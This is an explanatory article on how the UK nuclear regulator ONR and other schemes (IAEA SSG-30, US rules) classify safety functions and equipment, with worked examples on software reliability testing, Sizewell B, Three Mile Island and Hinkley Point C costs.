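Many suppliers can't show full compliance with the standards, so the company has to carry out compensating activities aimed at the particular weakness. For instance, if a supplier's design documents don't show which part of the code meets which requirement, the supplier may be able to document the links afterwards. ONR accepts this where the work was sound and only the record was poor.

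A small gap may be filled with other evidence. For example, ONR says that staff CVs and qualifications may be enough when a manufacturer has no formal staff development programme. The company still has to explain why the gap is minor.

A company can't count the same work towards both legs. If it uses static analysis to make up for weak checking by the supplier, the independent team has to do something suitably different, such as analysing the code with another tool. Otherwise both legs could miss the same faults because they rely on the same tool.

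### What changes with class

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards. One of them, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems across industry and ranks them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The table combines ONR's expectations for computer systems at nuclear power stations.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
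| Software standard | IEC 60880 | IEC 62138 | IEC 62138 |
| Computer hardware standard | IEC 60987 | IEC 60987 | IEC 61508 |
| Production: initial expectation for techniques | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| Production: who checks the work | A separate department, ideally under different managers | Competent people who didn't do the work | Competent people who didn't do the work |
| Production: code that tests of a safety system should exercise | Every line, branch and path | Every line and branch | Every line |
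| Independent: example of static analysis | As Class 2, plus boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors | Design review, control flow and data flow | Design review |
| Independent: separate review of whether the chosen checks are adequate | Yes | Possibly | Not specified |
| Failure claim that ONR accepts initially | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Best claim, with enough evidence | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

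Another standard, IEC 61513, sets general requirements for the whole system in all three classes. At other nuclear facilities, such as chemical plants, IEC 61508 is the main standard.

The step in the row on code coverage is much bigger than it looks. Each yes-or-no decision in a program creates two branches, and a path is one complete route through all the decisions. A program with ten independent decisions in sequence has 20 branches, which two well-chosen tests could cover, but 1,024 paths, each of which needs its own test. This is one reason ONR wants Class 1 programs to be simple.

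For a Class 1 safety system, ONR also wants someone to translate the machine code back into a form that can be compared with the specification, which can reveal errors introduced by the compiler. ONR suggests testing a Class 1 reactor safety system on site for an extended period, for example 12 months, before active commissioning.

Software in Classes 2 and 3 shares a standard, and the requirements change most between Class 1 and Class 2. For the emergency feedwater valves, by contrast, Classes 1 and 2 shared a design code, and the rules relaxed at Class 3.

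Within a class, the company can claim higher reliability if it provides more evidence. To claim one failure in 100 demands for a Class 3 system, it might apply the full range of SIL 1 techniques and a selection from SIL 2. It can't make the same claim by combining several everyday control computers, because ONR limits them as a group to about one failure in 10 demands unless the company justifies them as safety systems.

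### How many tests support a claim

Statistical testing quantifies part of this evidence. Testers simulate a long series of demands, chosen at random to match those the plant would produce, and count the failures.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each demand. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers run enough tests to make that probability no larger than a small number *a*, a system as bad as *p* would have had at most a chance *a* of getting through. A clean run therefore supports the claim that the failure probability is below *p*, with confidence 1 − *a*. The rule is:

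(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*, which gives *n* ≥ ln *a* ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When the failure probability *p* is small, the number of tests is close to −ln *a* ÷ *p*. At 99% confidence, *a* is 0.01 and −ln *a* is about 4.6, so the number of tests is about 4.6 ÷ *p*.

| Failure probability to support | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | 70 | 300 | 460 |
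| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence when a company uses the tests to justify the system itself, but accepts 50%, a best estimate, for probabilistic safety analysis. So after 46,000 tests without a failure, the company could claim one failure in 10,000 demands in its engineering case and about one in 66,000 as a best estimate.

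Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. If each simulated fault lasts ten minutes, running 46,000 tests takes about 320 days on one test rig. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 would take nearly nine years.

### What the test count assumes

The formula is reliable only if the tests meet several conditions:

- The testers must choose demands at random, with each kind appearing as often as it would at the plant.
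- No test may affect another, so the system has to start each one in the same state.
- Whoever or whatever judges the results, which testers call the oracle, must recognise every failure.
- The software and its configuration must be the same as those that the plant will use.

A large number of passed tests can be misleading if any of these conditions is broken. Suppose the program always fails in one kind of plant fault, which makes up a thousandth of real demands, and the testers leave that fault out. The program can pass all 46,000 tests and still fail once in 1,000 demands at the plant, ten times as often as claimed. If the testers instead run 4,600 different demands ten times each, and the program always responds to a given demand in the same way, the repeats add no information. The tests then support a claim no better than one failure in 1,000 demands.

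The oracle, which judges whether each test passed, matters just as much. If it misses half of all failures at random, 46,000 apparent successes support only a claim of no more than one failure in 5,000. More tests won't reveal a kind of failure that the oracle always misses.

Correcting a fault also changes the program. If the system fails on test 40,000 and the supplier fixes it, the earlier successes were those of the old version, so the safest course is to restart the tests. A program that kept learning after installation would keep changing, so the same problem would arise continually.

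According to ONR, much of the effort in statistical testing goes into working out realistic demands and building the equipment that feeds them to the system. The method also doesn't suit systems that run continuously, because they don't face separate demands. Under its current principles, ONR strongly recommends statistical testing but treats it as support for the engineering evidence. The industry uses the technique, and the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* connects that use to research done there between 2001 and 2007.

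### The dispute over Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was the first reactor in the UK with a computerised primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a fault occurs. The designers planned this system to protect against all faults, with a secondary system without computers as a backup for the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which then regulated nuclear safety, refused to let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard, the Inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and thorough testing from prototype to finished system. These demands closely resemble the two legs that ONR uses today.

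The independent work included static analysis. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers an analysis with the MALPAS toolset. It also cites work by Nuclear Electric on showing that the contents of memory chips match the source code. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the software was harder to analyse and understand because its designers had made it highly configurable so that future plants could use it.

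The claim for the two protection systems together was one failure in 10 million demands. According to ONR, this is typically divided into one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary. The secondary system therefore had the stronger claim, and the justification relied on its being simple hardware.

Critics doubted both parts of the argument. The Independent reported that members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not be a sufficient backup. The British Computer Society sent an open letter about the software. Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of the safety critical software group behind the criticism, asked whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Roy White of Nuclear Electric told the newspaper that the safety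 case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

The inspectorate considered that the society's letter raised no new safety issues (Hansard, 1993). In October 1993 it was still assessing the safety case (later entry in Hansard, 1993). The reactor eventually went into service with the computerised system.

White's answer was correct, but it addressed only part of the criticism. The table applies the claimed figures to two invented faults, one that the secondary system covers and one that it doesn't.

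| | Fault once a year, both systems respond | Fault once in 10,000 years, primary system only |
|---|---|---|
| Primary fails 1 in 1,000 demands | Unprotected once in 10 million years | Unprotected once in 10 million years |
| Primary fails 1 in 100 demands | Unprotected once in 1 million years | Unprotected once in 1 million years |

The plant could tolerate an imperfect program, as White said, but it still needed one that failed no more than about once in 1,000 demands. Wichmann asked whether anyone could know that a program of 100,000 lines was that reliable. Statistical testing alone would need about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure to support that failure rate at 99% confidence. The first column also depends on the two systems failing independently.

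Simple hardware in the backup made independence easier to defend. Littlewood and colleagues argue that claims of extremely high reliability are "not believable" when they assume that two different programs fail independently. Two programming teams may, for instance, work from the same mistaken specification. ONR still calls the question open despite significant research. Where a plant needs protection that fails less than once in 10,000 demands, ONR expects one of the systems to use simple hardware, although a company may make a special case for using two different computer systems instead.

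Years of safe operation can't settle the dispute. Littlewood and colleagues point out that safety-critical computers had a successful record by 1998, but it was far too short to show that any system was free of dangerous design faults.

The same kind of analysis continues at newer plants such as Hinkley Point C, where an independent team has to check the reactor protection software before anyone loads fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the contractor, Atkins, chose the MALPAS toolset and expected the work to be the largest formal proof completed with it.

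### Bought-in smart instruments

Many ordinary instruments now contain software. A "smart" temperature sensor, for example, may use a microprocessor to correct its readings. The plant's staff can adjust a few settings but can't change what the device does. ONR still expects the company to justify it as a computer-based system.

Manufacturers usually design these devices for general industry and not to nuclear standards, so British companies assess production against IEC 61508. They also have to persuade the manufacturer to share confidential documents and, if possible, the source code. A nuclear company that wants twenty sensors may have little influence over a manufacturer that sells thousands elsewhere.

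ONR gives an example of how the evidence might grow with class, though it doesn't present this as a fixed list.

| Evidence | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production techniques | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Type tests, commissioning tests, maintenance records, previous use, manufacturer's record and hardware failure analysis | Basic set | Basic set | Basic set |
| Static and dynamic analysis, and a desk review of the source code | If appropriate | Basic set | Basic set |
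| Certification by an independent body, with supporting evidence | If appropriate | Basic set | Basic set |
| Statistical testing, independent safety assessment and review of software tools | If appropriate | If appropriate | Basic set |

The Class 1 column stops at SIL 3. ONR says that only a SIL 4 system should have a claimed reliability of one failure in 10,000 demands, so a company that used a smart device in Class 1 would presumably have to claim lower reliability.

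The evidence a company needs often depends on whether it can get the source code. For a Class 3 device, ONR expects the company to analyse any code it can get as far as is practicable, but a wider range of tests may be enough if it can't get the code. For a Class 2 device, statistical testing may replace code analysis, but the company has to show that it made all reasonably practicable attempts to get the code. If the company claims only one failure in 10 demands, published information from an accredited test house may support the production evidence, provided the company has checked that the information applies.

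Kuball (2024) describes how EDF divides the work. The production leg uses EMPHASIS, an assessment of the manufacturer's processes. The licence holder or its agent then selects further measures that focus on the intended use, such as proof test records, static analysis or tests that treat the device as a closed box. Kuball notes that IEC 61508 also lists closed-box testing among the techniques for validating software. A company therefore must be clear about which tests are the manufacturer's and which are independent.

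Some companies assess a device once and then use it in several places. ONR allows this but wants evidence for each use. A sensor that has worked well in a pipe where the temperature changes slowly may respond too late in a furnace that can heat up within seconds.

### Programmable systems in the 2026 draft

In its draft principles, ONR replaces "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems". The new term explicitly includes field programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Such a chip may not run a program one instruction at a time, so a supplier could argue that it isn't a computer. But its designers can make the same kinds of mistakes as programmers, and any such mistake will be in every copy of the chip.

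The wider term changes less in practice than it might seem to, because inspectors following the 2023 guide already treat these chips like software. A separate standard, IEC 62566, covers chips that perform Category A functions.

The draft principle, EDS.21, is much shorter than the one it would replace. In simpler language, ONR still asks for both a good production approach and an independent assessment whose extent depends on the reliability claimed. But the draft omits the recommendation of statistical testing and the expectation that companies compensate for weaknesses in production. In the revision, ONR generally aims to separate its main expectations from detailed guidance, so these omissions don't necessarily mean it will accept less evidence.

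The wording on backup systems in ONR's draft is also weaker than the international text. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association says that a reactor "shall" have a different means of protection if the company can't demonstrate a computer system's integrity with high confidence. ONR says only that companies "may" design diverse systems in that situation, and doesn't say that one of them should be free of software.

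The 2023 guide keeps that expectation, the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the detailed requirements for each class. It is due for review in December 2026.

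## How do other classification schemes compare with the UK's?

Like ONR's scheme, the IAEA's has three categories and three classes, but it sets no dose figures and gives more weight to when in an accident the plant needs a function. US regulators traditionally sorted equipment into only two groups, and later added measures of risk. All these schemes would normally put a reactor's main emergency cooling pump in the top group. They differ over backup pumps, long-term cooling and equipment that protects only workers.

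### From the 1979 guide to SSG-30

In 1979 the IAEA published a guide to safety functions and component classification for three types of reactor. It withdrew the guide in 2000 because the recommendations didn't comply with its new design requirements. The next guide, *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-30), came out in May 2014. ONR aligned its guidance with SSG-30 in 2015.

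Earlier IAEA guides did not explain how to get from the broad aim of protecting people to a list of important equipment. As a result, according to the IAEA, designers mostly ranked equipment based on experience and analysis of particular designs. SSG-30 sets out the missing steps, in which designers identify the functions the plant needs in every state, including normal operation, then categorise them, classify the equipment and choose the engineering rules. The IAEA wrote the guide for new power plants of any type and left each country to decide how to treat older ones.

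The drafting was difficult. The IAEA's nuclear safety standards committee did not accept an earlier version, partly because of how it treated defence in depth. Eleven countries and several industry and standards bodies commented on a later draft, *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), and the record of their comments runs to 69 pages.

### What countries disagreed about

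The draft recommended a "constant risk approach", in which an event may have worse consequences only if it is correspondingly rarer. For example, if a mild fault happens once in ten years and a severe one once in 10,000, the severe one may do 1,000 times as much harm for the same risk. On this reasoning, designers can follow looser rules for equipment that limits severe accidents, because the plant will hardly ever need it. South Korea and Canada replied that the Fukushima accident had shown the concept to be risky. Others complained that the IAEA hadn't defined the term or that the approach would be hard to apply.

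The IAEA deleted the phrase but kept much of the reasoning. It refused South Korea's request to remove the example about severe accidents, because the example reflected what countries already did. It accepted a French suggestion to say that the rules "may" be less stringent instead of "are". The South Korean objection still applies to the published guide. If designers underestimate how often severe accidents happen, they will have applied the looser rules to equipment that matters a great deal.

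Britain asked the IAEA to add a footnote to SSG-30 describing the British method, which starts from the unmitigated dose. It argued that designers can calculate this dose early, when they know the radiological hazard but not yet the details of the equipment. The IAEA considered the footnote unnecessary and left it out.

Britain had more success on timing. The draft allowed a lower category for functions that the plant needs only later in an accident. British reviewers objected that what matters is whether the plant has reached a controlled state, which can take seconds or more than 12 hours, and that elapsed time is only a by-product of how the plant responds. Ukraine added that having time to restore a function doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In the published guide, the category depends on whether a function helps the plant reach a controlled state or a safe state. Time can still lower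 the class of equipment, but only if the designer can show that the equipment will be reliable enough, for example because staff have time to repair it. ONR takes a similar position on the pump for a fuel pond.

The US wanted stricter rules for the lower classes. It proposed that every system that responds to a design basis accident, whatever its class, should have spare equipment, physical separation, qualification for accident conditions and nuclear-grade quality assurance. The IAEA replied that Class 2 systems already needed spare equipment and independence. It rejected a general rule for Class 3, which includes both essential equipment for severe accidents and systems with only a minor link to safety.

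Several reviewers also struggled with "design provisions", the IAEA's term for items that protect people mainly by not failing, such as a reactor vessel, a shielding wall or high-quality pipework. Designers assign these items directly to a class according to the harm their failure would cause. Finland called the concept "not understandable", and Poland wanted to return to the earlier draft, which ranked every item by its function. The IAEA added examples but kept the term, because accident analysis tends to miss such items. ONR doesn't need this separate route because it treats a wall or a vessel as the means of delivering a function, such as shielding or confinement.

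Some evidence suggests the long revision helped. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reported that its trials of the draft depended less on each user's interpretation than trials of previous versions.

### How the IAEA ranks a function

Under SSG-30, the analyst first judges how severe the consequences would be if the function failed.

| Severity | What the failure could cause, at worst |
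|---|---|
| High | A release above the regulator's limits for design basis accidents, or plant conditions outside the acceptance criteria for them |
| Medium | A release above the limits for anticipated operational occurrences, or plant conditions outside the design limits for them |
| Low | Doses to workers above authorised limits |

An anticipated operational occurrence is a relatively mild fault that designers expect during the plant's life, such as a loss of the normal water supply. The analyst then combines the severity with the function's purpose. The IAEA numbers its categories 1 to 3, and its category 1 corresponds to the British Category A.

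| Purpose of the function | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a controlled state after an anticipated occurrence or a design basis accident | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reach and maintain a safe state | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Limit accidents beyond the design basis | 2 or 3 | Not categorised | Not categorised |

The frequency of a fault affects the category less here than on ONR's charts. A function that brings the plant under control gets the same category whether the fault happens once in ten years or once in 10,000 years. Frequency mainly matters when a fault is so rare that the designers treat it as beyond the design basis.

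The IAEA also lets analysts take some account of other functions when they categorise one. To avoid "over-categorization", they assume for an anticipated occurrence that every other independent function works. Suppose the normal water supply stops and the main emergency pump fails, but an independent backup cools the reactor in time. The plant might exceed its limits for a mild fault but not those for an accident. The severity would then be medium, and the main pump's function would be in IAEA category 2. An ONR inspector would expect the analyst to ignore the backup and put the function in Category A.

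This difference often disappears in practice. If the same pump also has to respond to a design basis accident, such as a broken pipe, the allowance doesn't apply and the function takes the higher category. The schemes are most likely to differ on functions that the plant needs only for mild faults.

The UK and IAEA schemes can also classify danger to workers differently. ONR's on-site chart can put a function in Category A because its failure could kill one operator. Under SSG-30, a worker dose above the authorised limit counts only as low severity, however large the dose. A literal reading would put the shielding tank in Class 3, because a leak would expose the operator to direct radiation without releasing radioactive material. ONR would put the tank in Class 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because SSG-30 is for power plants and the IAEA expects users to adjust it for other facilities.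 But a company that applied it unchanged to a laboratory or a waste plant could badly underestimate the danger to its staff.

Under SSG-30, designers start with a class number that matches the function's category, so all the equipment for a category 1 function starts in Class 1. They don't sort the equipment into principal, significant and other means, as the UK scheme does. SSG-30 treats a backup as a separate function with its own, lower category. The backup usually ends up in Class 2 under either scheme.

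The final check is much the same in the UK and IAEA schemes. The IAEA expects the classes to agree with the probabilistic analysis, and wants an explanation where they don't. The UK had asked for this wording in its comments.

### The standard for control and electrical systems

A separate standard, IEC 61226, covers the sensors, logic and electricity supply that the pump in this example depends on. BSI's *Nuclear power plants* (2021) is the British version of the edition the IEC published in 2020. The IEC had told the IAEA in 2012 that it would review the standard to match the new guide. The 2020 edition adopts the IAEA's terms and recommendations, and covers electrical power systems for the first time.

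IEC 61226 categorises functions as A, B or C, as ONR does, and leaves functions with no direct safety role uncategorised. The category determines how much assurance is needed that a function will work on demand, survive its environment and meet its quality standards. The most important function a system performs sets the system's class. This rule matters especially for programmable systems, because one system often performs many functions.

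European standards bodies had until July 2024 to withdraw national standards that conflicted with this one, although governments may still set stricter rules. A supplier of control equipment can therefore work to similar definitions in much of Europe. It still has to translate between IAEA and IEC labels, because "1" can mean a category or a class in an IAEA document but only a class in an IEC one.

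### One cooling function in three schemes

Suppose a reactor has four systems for removing decay heat, and the failure of any of them would have severe consequences. A main pump starts automatically after a fault, and a backup of a different design starts if the main pump fails. A third system takes over once the reactor is under control, and a fourth injects water if the fuel has melted.

| Equipment | ONR | IAEA | Older US division |
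|---|---|---|---|
| Main emergency pump | Category A, Class 1 | Category 1, Class 1 | Safety-related |
| Backup pump | Category A, Class 2 | Category 2, Class 2 | Non-safety-related, if the accident analysis doesn't rely on it |
| Long-term cooling | Category A or B, so Class 1 or 2 | Category 2, Class 2 | Safety-related |
| Water injection after the fuel melts | Decided case by case | Category 3, Class 3 | Non-safety-related |

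The schemes differ most clearly on long-term cooling. The IAEA puts it in the middle category because the reactor is already under control when the system starts. US rules put it in the top group because the plant needs it to stay safely shut down. Under ONR's approach, the category depends on the company's scheme and on whether staff could restore cooling in time if it stopped.

The US division has no middle group. An item is safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after a design basis event to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down safely and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit accidents with large off-site doses. Everything else is non-safety-related. In the example, the backup pump could therefore fall outside the nuclear quality rules, even though it is the only protection left if the main pump fails.

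### Adding risk to the US division

Since 2004 a US rule, 10 CFR 50.69, has let operators divide each of the two groups again by how much an item contributes to the whole plant's safety. This produces four numbered risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: keeps the existing nuclear requirements | RISC-3: loses many of them, but must still be able to do its job |
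| Non-safety-related | RISC-2: gets extra attention | RISC-4: ordinary commercial treatment |

One way to measure an item's significance is to estimate how much the accident rate would rise if it never worked. Suppose a plant has a severe accident about once in 100,000 years, according to its probabilistic analysis. Losing a certain safety-related drain valve would raise that rate by 1%, while losing a certain non-safety-related diesel generator would make it five times as high. US analysts commonly treat a doubling as a sign that an item is significant, so the valve could go into RISC-3 and the generator into RISC-2. The operator could then spend less on the valve and more on the generator.

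The main danger is that many small relaxations add up. If 200 valves each contribute 0.05% of the accident rate, together they contribute 10%. If cheaper parts and fewer tests made all of them fail three times as often, the plant's accident rate would rise by about 20%, even though no single valve looked important. The rule therefore requires operators to show that the total increase in risk would be small.

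British companies use probabilistic analysis mainly as a check on fixed engineering rules. The US approach makes better use of what analysts know about risk, but depends more on their model. An item the model leaves out may look unimportant only because nobody has calculated its effect.

### A method for advanced reactors

The US nuclear industry has developed a further method for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. Redd, Fleming and Afzali (2018), in *SSC Safety Classification and Performance Requirements for Advanced Non-LWRs*, describe this work, which the power company Southern Company led and the US Department of Energy helped to fund. The method has three classes:

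- safety-related;
- non-safety-related with special treatment;
- non-safety-related with no special treatment.

The designers start with a probabilistic model of the plant and compare the frequency and dose of each event sequence with a target line on a chart. The chart resembles ONR's, but it uses the dose people would receive in that sequence, allowing for any equipment that works, rather than the unmitigated dose.

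For the more serious sequences, the designers identify the functions that keep the dose within the limits. They choose one set of equipment to perform each function, and only that set becomes safety-related. Suppose a reactor can lose heat through a steam system, a pumped cooling circuit or natural air circulation. If the designers choose air circulation, they have to show, under pessimistic assumptions, that the safety-related equipment can keep doses within the legal limit without the other two.

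The pumped circuit then goes through two more tests. It gets special treatment if the plant needs it to keep any event within the target, or if it contributes significantly to total risk. If neither applies, it still gets special treatment if the plant needs it for defence in depth. Otherwise it gets none, and the owner decides how reliable it should be.

Choosing one set of equipment has much the same effect as ONR's rule that a company must name a principal means, but the two schemes treat the middle group differently. ONR links Class 2 to a range of reliability and a set of engineering expectations, whereas Redd and colleagues derive each item's reliability and treatment from the plant's own analysis. Their method suits unusual designs for which no standard list exists, but it relies heavily on a probabilistic model of a reactor that has little or no operating history.

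### Foreign reactor designs in Britain

A company that wants to build a foreign design in Britain has to justify it in British terms. The EPR originally used a French scheme in which F1A functions brought the reactor to a controlled state, F1B functions brought it to a safe state and F2 functions had a lesser role. By 2012, EDF and AREVA had replaced these labels with Categories A to C and Classes 1 to 3 in their report for the UK version.

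In a joint statement in November 2009, the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators said that the EPR's control and safety systems had too many complex connections between them. If both systems could fail together, giving one of them a high class would provide much less protection than it appeared to. EDF and AREVA later added a non-computerised safety system to the UK design. This gave the plant another way to respond if its computers failed, which reclassifying the existing systems would not have done.

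The AP1000, a reactor designed by the US company Westinghouse, relies on gravity and natural circulation for its safety-related cooling, so US rules allow its ordinary cooling pumps and standby diesel generators to be non-safety-related. ONR's definitions don't allow such a sharp division. Even if natural circulation were the principal means of cooling, pumps that contribute to cooling would go into Class 2 or 3, normally along with their electricity supply.

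### When the threat is a person

ONR also applies the two rankings to security. Its guide CNS-TAST-GD-11.4.5 covers how companies categorise security functions, such as detecting an intruder, and classify the equipment that performs them, such as cameras and barriers. As in safety, companies categorise the function before they classify the equipment.

The consequences of failure are fairly easy to carry over to security. An analyst can ask what would happen if someone stole nuclear material or sabotaged a cooling system. Frequency is much harder to carry over because an attacker doesn't strike at random. A saboteur might wait to disable a pump until its backup is out for maintenance.

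Suppose an intruder can enter a site by three routes, on which guards detect 99%, 95% and 50% of intruders respectively. An intruder who picked a route at random would get in undetected about 19% of the time, but one who had studied the site would take the weakest route and get in undetected half the time. Raising detection on the second route from 95% to 99% would slightly reduce the chance of success for an intruder who chose at random, but not for one who had studied the site.

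Security planners therefore replace the frequency of a fault with a description of assumed attackers, known as a design basis threat. It specifies how many attackers there are, what they may know, what tools and weapons they carry, and whether an employee helps them. The company has to show that its protection would defeat them, without claiming that an attack is unlikely. Like a design basis fault, this gives designers a fixed test. But officials have to revise it when attackers gain new abilities, and equipment that once passed may then fail without having changed.

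The class of a security device also depends on whether it detects an intruder early enough for guards to respond. Suppose an intruder needs three minutes to get from the fence to an inner door and five more to reach the nuclear material, while guards take six minutes to respond. A sensor on the fence gives the guards eight minutes, which is enough, but a sensor on the door gives them only five. Even if the door sensor never misses anyone, it can't be the principal means of triggering the response unless the company strengthens the door or brings the guards closer.

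Safety and security requirements can also conflict over the same equipment. The IAEA wants designers to plan the two together so that neither weakens the other. An inner door that delays an intruder might also slow down an operator who has to reach a valve after a fault. If the door has a high security class and the valve has a high safety class, the company has to show that staff can open the door in time, even if the power has failed.

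## Does classification make plants safer, and what does it cost?

Classification could make a plant safer by directing attention to the equipment that matters most and by requiring stricter treatment of it, which can make it fail less often. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what can happen when engineers misjudge which equipment matters most. It is harder to show how much stricter treatment improves reliability, because high-class and ordinary equipment seldom do the same job. Classification can also be expensive. At Hinkley Point C, a higher class for some cooling equipment and an extra control system together added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost.

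### The valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. About half the core melted, although little radioactive material reached the public.

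Under the two-group US division described earlier, the relief valve was not safety-related. Other valves protected the reactor from excess pressure, so the plant could cope if this one failed to open. But the plant needed it to close, because an open relief valve drains the reactor much as a broken pipe would. The operators also had no direct way to see whether the valve was open. A control room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, even if it stayed open.

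President Carter set up a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. One of its many criticisms was of the sharp division between safety-related equipment, which was strictly reviewed, and other equipment, which was exempt from most requirements even when it could affect safety. The commission wanted regulators to rank equipment by its importance to the safety of the whole plant.

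The British scheme does this with its three classes, and it also starts from functions. An analyst who applied it to the relief valve should find three functions.

| Function | If it fails | Likely treatment in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Open to relieve pressure | Other valves open instead | A lower class, because this valve is only a backup |
| Close and keep the water in | The reactor loses coolant | Category A; Class 1, or Class 2 if the safety case relies mainly on a separate shut-off valve |
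| Show whether the valve is closed | Operators may miss the leak | A high class if the safety case relies on operators to stop the leak |

The valve would take the highest class that any of these functions required, but only if the analyst thought of the second and third. An analyst who listed only "relieve pressure" would put the valve in a low class under the British scheme too.

A top grade for the valve wouldn't have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island by itself. The emergency injection pumps were safety-related, and they started automatically within minutes. The operators then cut back the flow because a misleading water level made them think the reactor system was too full. Operators had made the same mistake in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a similar valve stuck open. That reactor was at low power, and its operators found the leak after about 20 minutes.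 Better training and a warning from Davis-Besse might have helped at Three Mile Island as much as a better valve.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to show operators directly whether these valves were open or closed. Since 1996, US maintenance rules have also covered some equipment outside the safety-related group, including items whose failure could shut down the reactor or disable safety-related equipment. The optional four-way division in 10 CFR 50.69 comes closer to the ranking that Kemeny's commission wanted. ONR addresses the same weakness by asking whether an item's own failure could start a fault.

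### Does stricter treatment make equipment more reliable?

A simple comparison of failure rates between nuclear-grade and commercial equipment could easily mislead, because the equipment may be used differently. An emergency pump may stand idle for a month between tests and seize from lack of use, while a commercial pump that runs every day can wear out. A difference in their failure rates might therefore have nothing to do with how well they were made.

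Reporting rules can distort the comparison too. Part 21, a US regulation, requires firms that supply safety-related components to notify the NRC in writing of safety-related defects. If suppliers of ordinary pumps have no such duty, the nuclear-grade pumps could look worse simply because more of their defects are on record.

A fair study would therefore need to be large and compare similar pumps that do similar work and are tested in similar ways. Suppose ordinary pumps fail to start once in 100 attempts and nuclear-grade pumps once in 200. Researchers would need about 4,700 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With monthly tests, they would need about 40 pumps of each kind for ten years, which a large industry could manage. If the rates were once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, they would need about 390 pumps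 of each kind over the same period.

The benefit of some parts of the treatment is clear even without such a study. A second pump helps when the first breaks, and a test in hot steam can reveal a valve that would jam in an accident. Extra records and supplier audits are less certain to help, because they improve reliability only if they lead someone to find or prevent a defect.

A part's label also doesn't guarantee that it received the treatment its class requires. US plants can buy an ordinary commercial part and "dedicate" it, which means checking the features that matter for safety and accepting it for safety-related use. NRC inspectors have repeatedly found faults in how companies do this and in how they comply with Part 21, despite the regulator's guidance and outreach. A study that relied on labels could therefore count poorly checked parts as nuclear-grade.

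Regulators' own staff have disagreed about how much the stricter treatment matters. According to NIRS, a US group that campaigns against nuclear power, one NRC rule allowed commercial-grade parts in some safety-related equipment and was expected to save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. NRC staff formally dissented, citing serious safety concerns. Specialists' dissents deserve attention, but they are predictions, and failure records from before and after such a change would be better evidence if the equipment was tested the same way throughout.

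A special design can even make equipment worse. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, found that British projects had used bespoke designs for items from bolts to cranes where standard products would have worked, and that the results were expensive and hard to operate and maintain. A standard crane may also have hundreds of identical machines in use, and the manufacturer has already learned from their failures what to fix.

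### What a higher class costs

The design for Hinkley Point C came from Flamanville 3 in France, which has two different systems for control and protection. To meet British expectations, the designers added the non-computerised safety system described earlier. They also put the air conditioning that cools the control equipment in a higher class than at Flamanville.

According to Fingleton, the third system needed 76 more equipment cabinets in each of the station's two units and took over ten years to design. The control panels in the main control room had to double in size. The new system and the higher class together required more air conditioning equipment, and the buildings that house it needed two more floors.

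Fingleton gives one total, "hundreds of millions", and doesn't divide it between the new system and the higher class. The new system probably accounts for much of it, since it needed its own cabinets and controls. The total is also hard to check, because Fingleton doesn't cite the evidence for his case studies, partly to protect the people who supplied it.

The air conditioning shows how a class can raise costs without requiring better parts. EDF and AREVA allowed a non-nuclear code for one Class 1 air conditioning system, but the single failure criterion may still mean more units, electricity and space. The designers might avoid some of that cost if they could show the control equipment would survive without cooling for as long as the plant needed it.

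Only some of the review's other examples have much to do with classes.

| Case | Effect | Connection with classes |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake protection at a new Atomic Weapons Establishment facility | A less demanding approach saved about £94 million and nine months | Close: class helps to determine what must survive an earthquake |
| Fuel pool of a proposed boiling water reactor | Inspectors questioned how high the design lifted fuel; one alternative needed a 230-metre ramp | Slight: they applied a limit from a different type of reactor |
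| Extra air filters for the same reactor | Very small reduction in emissions | Slight: the filters were for routine emissions |
| Asbestos removal at Winfrith in Dorset | A 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million | None: a change of regulators led to a second licence |

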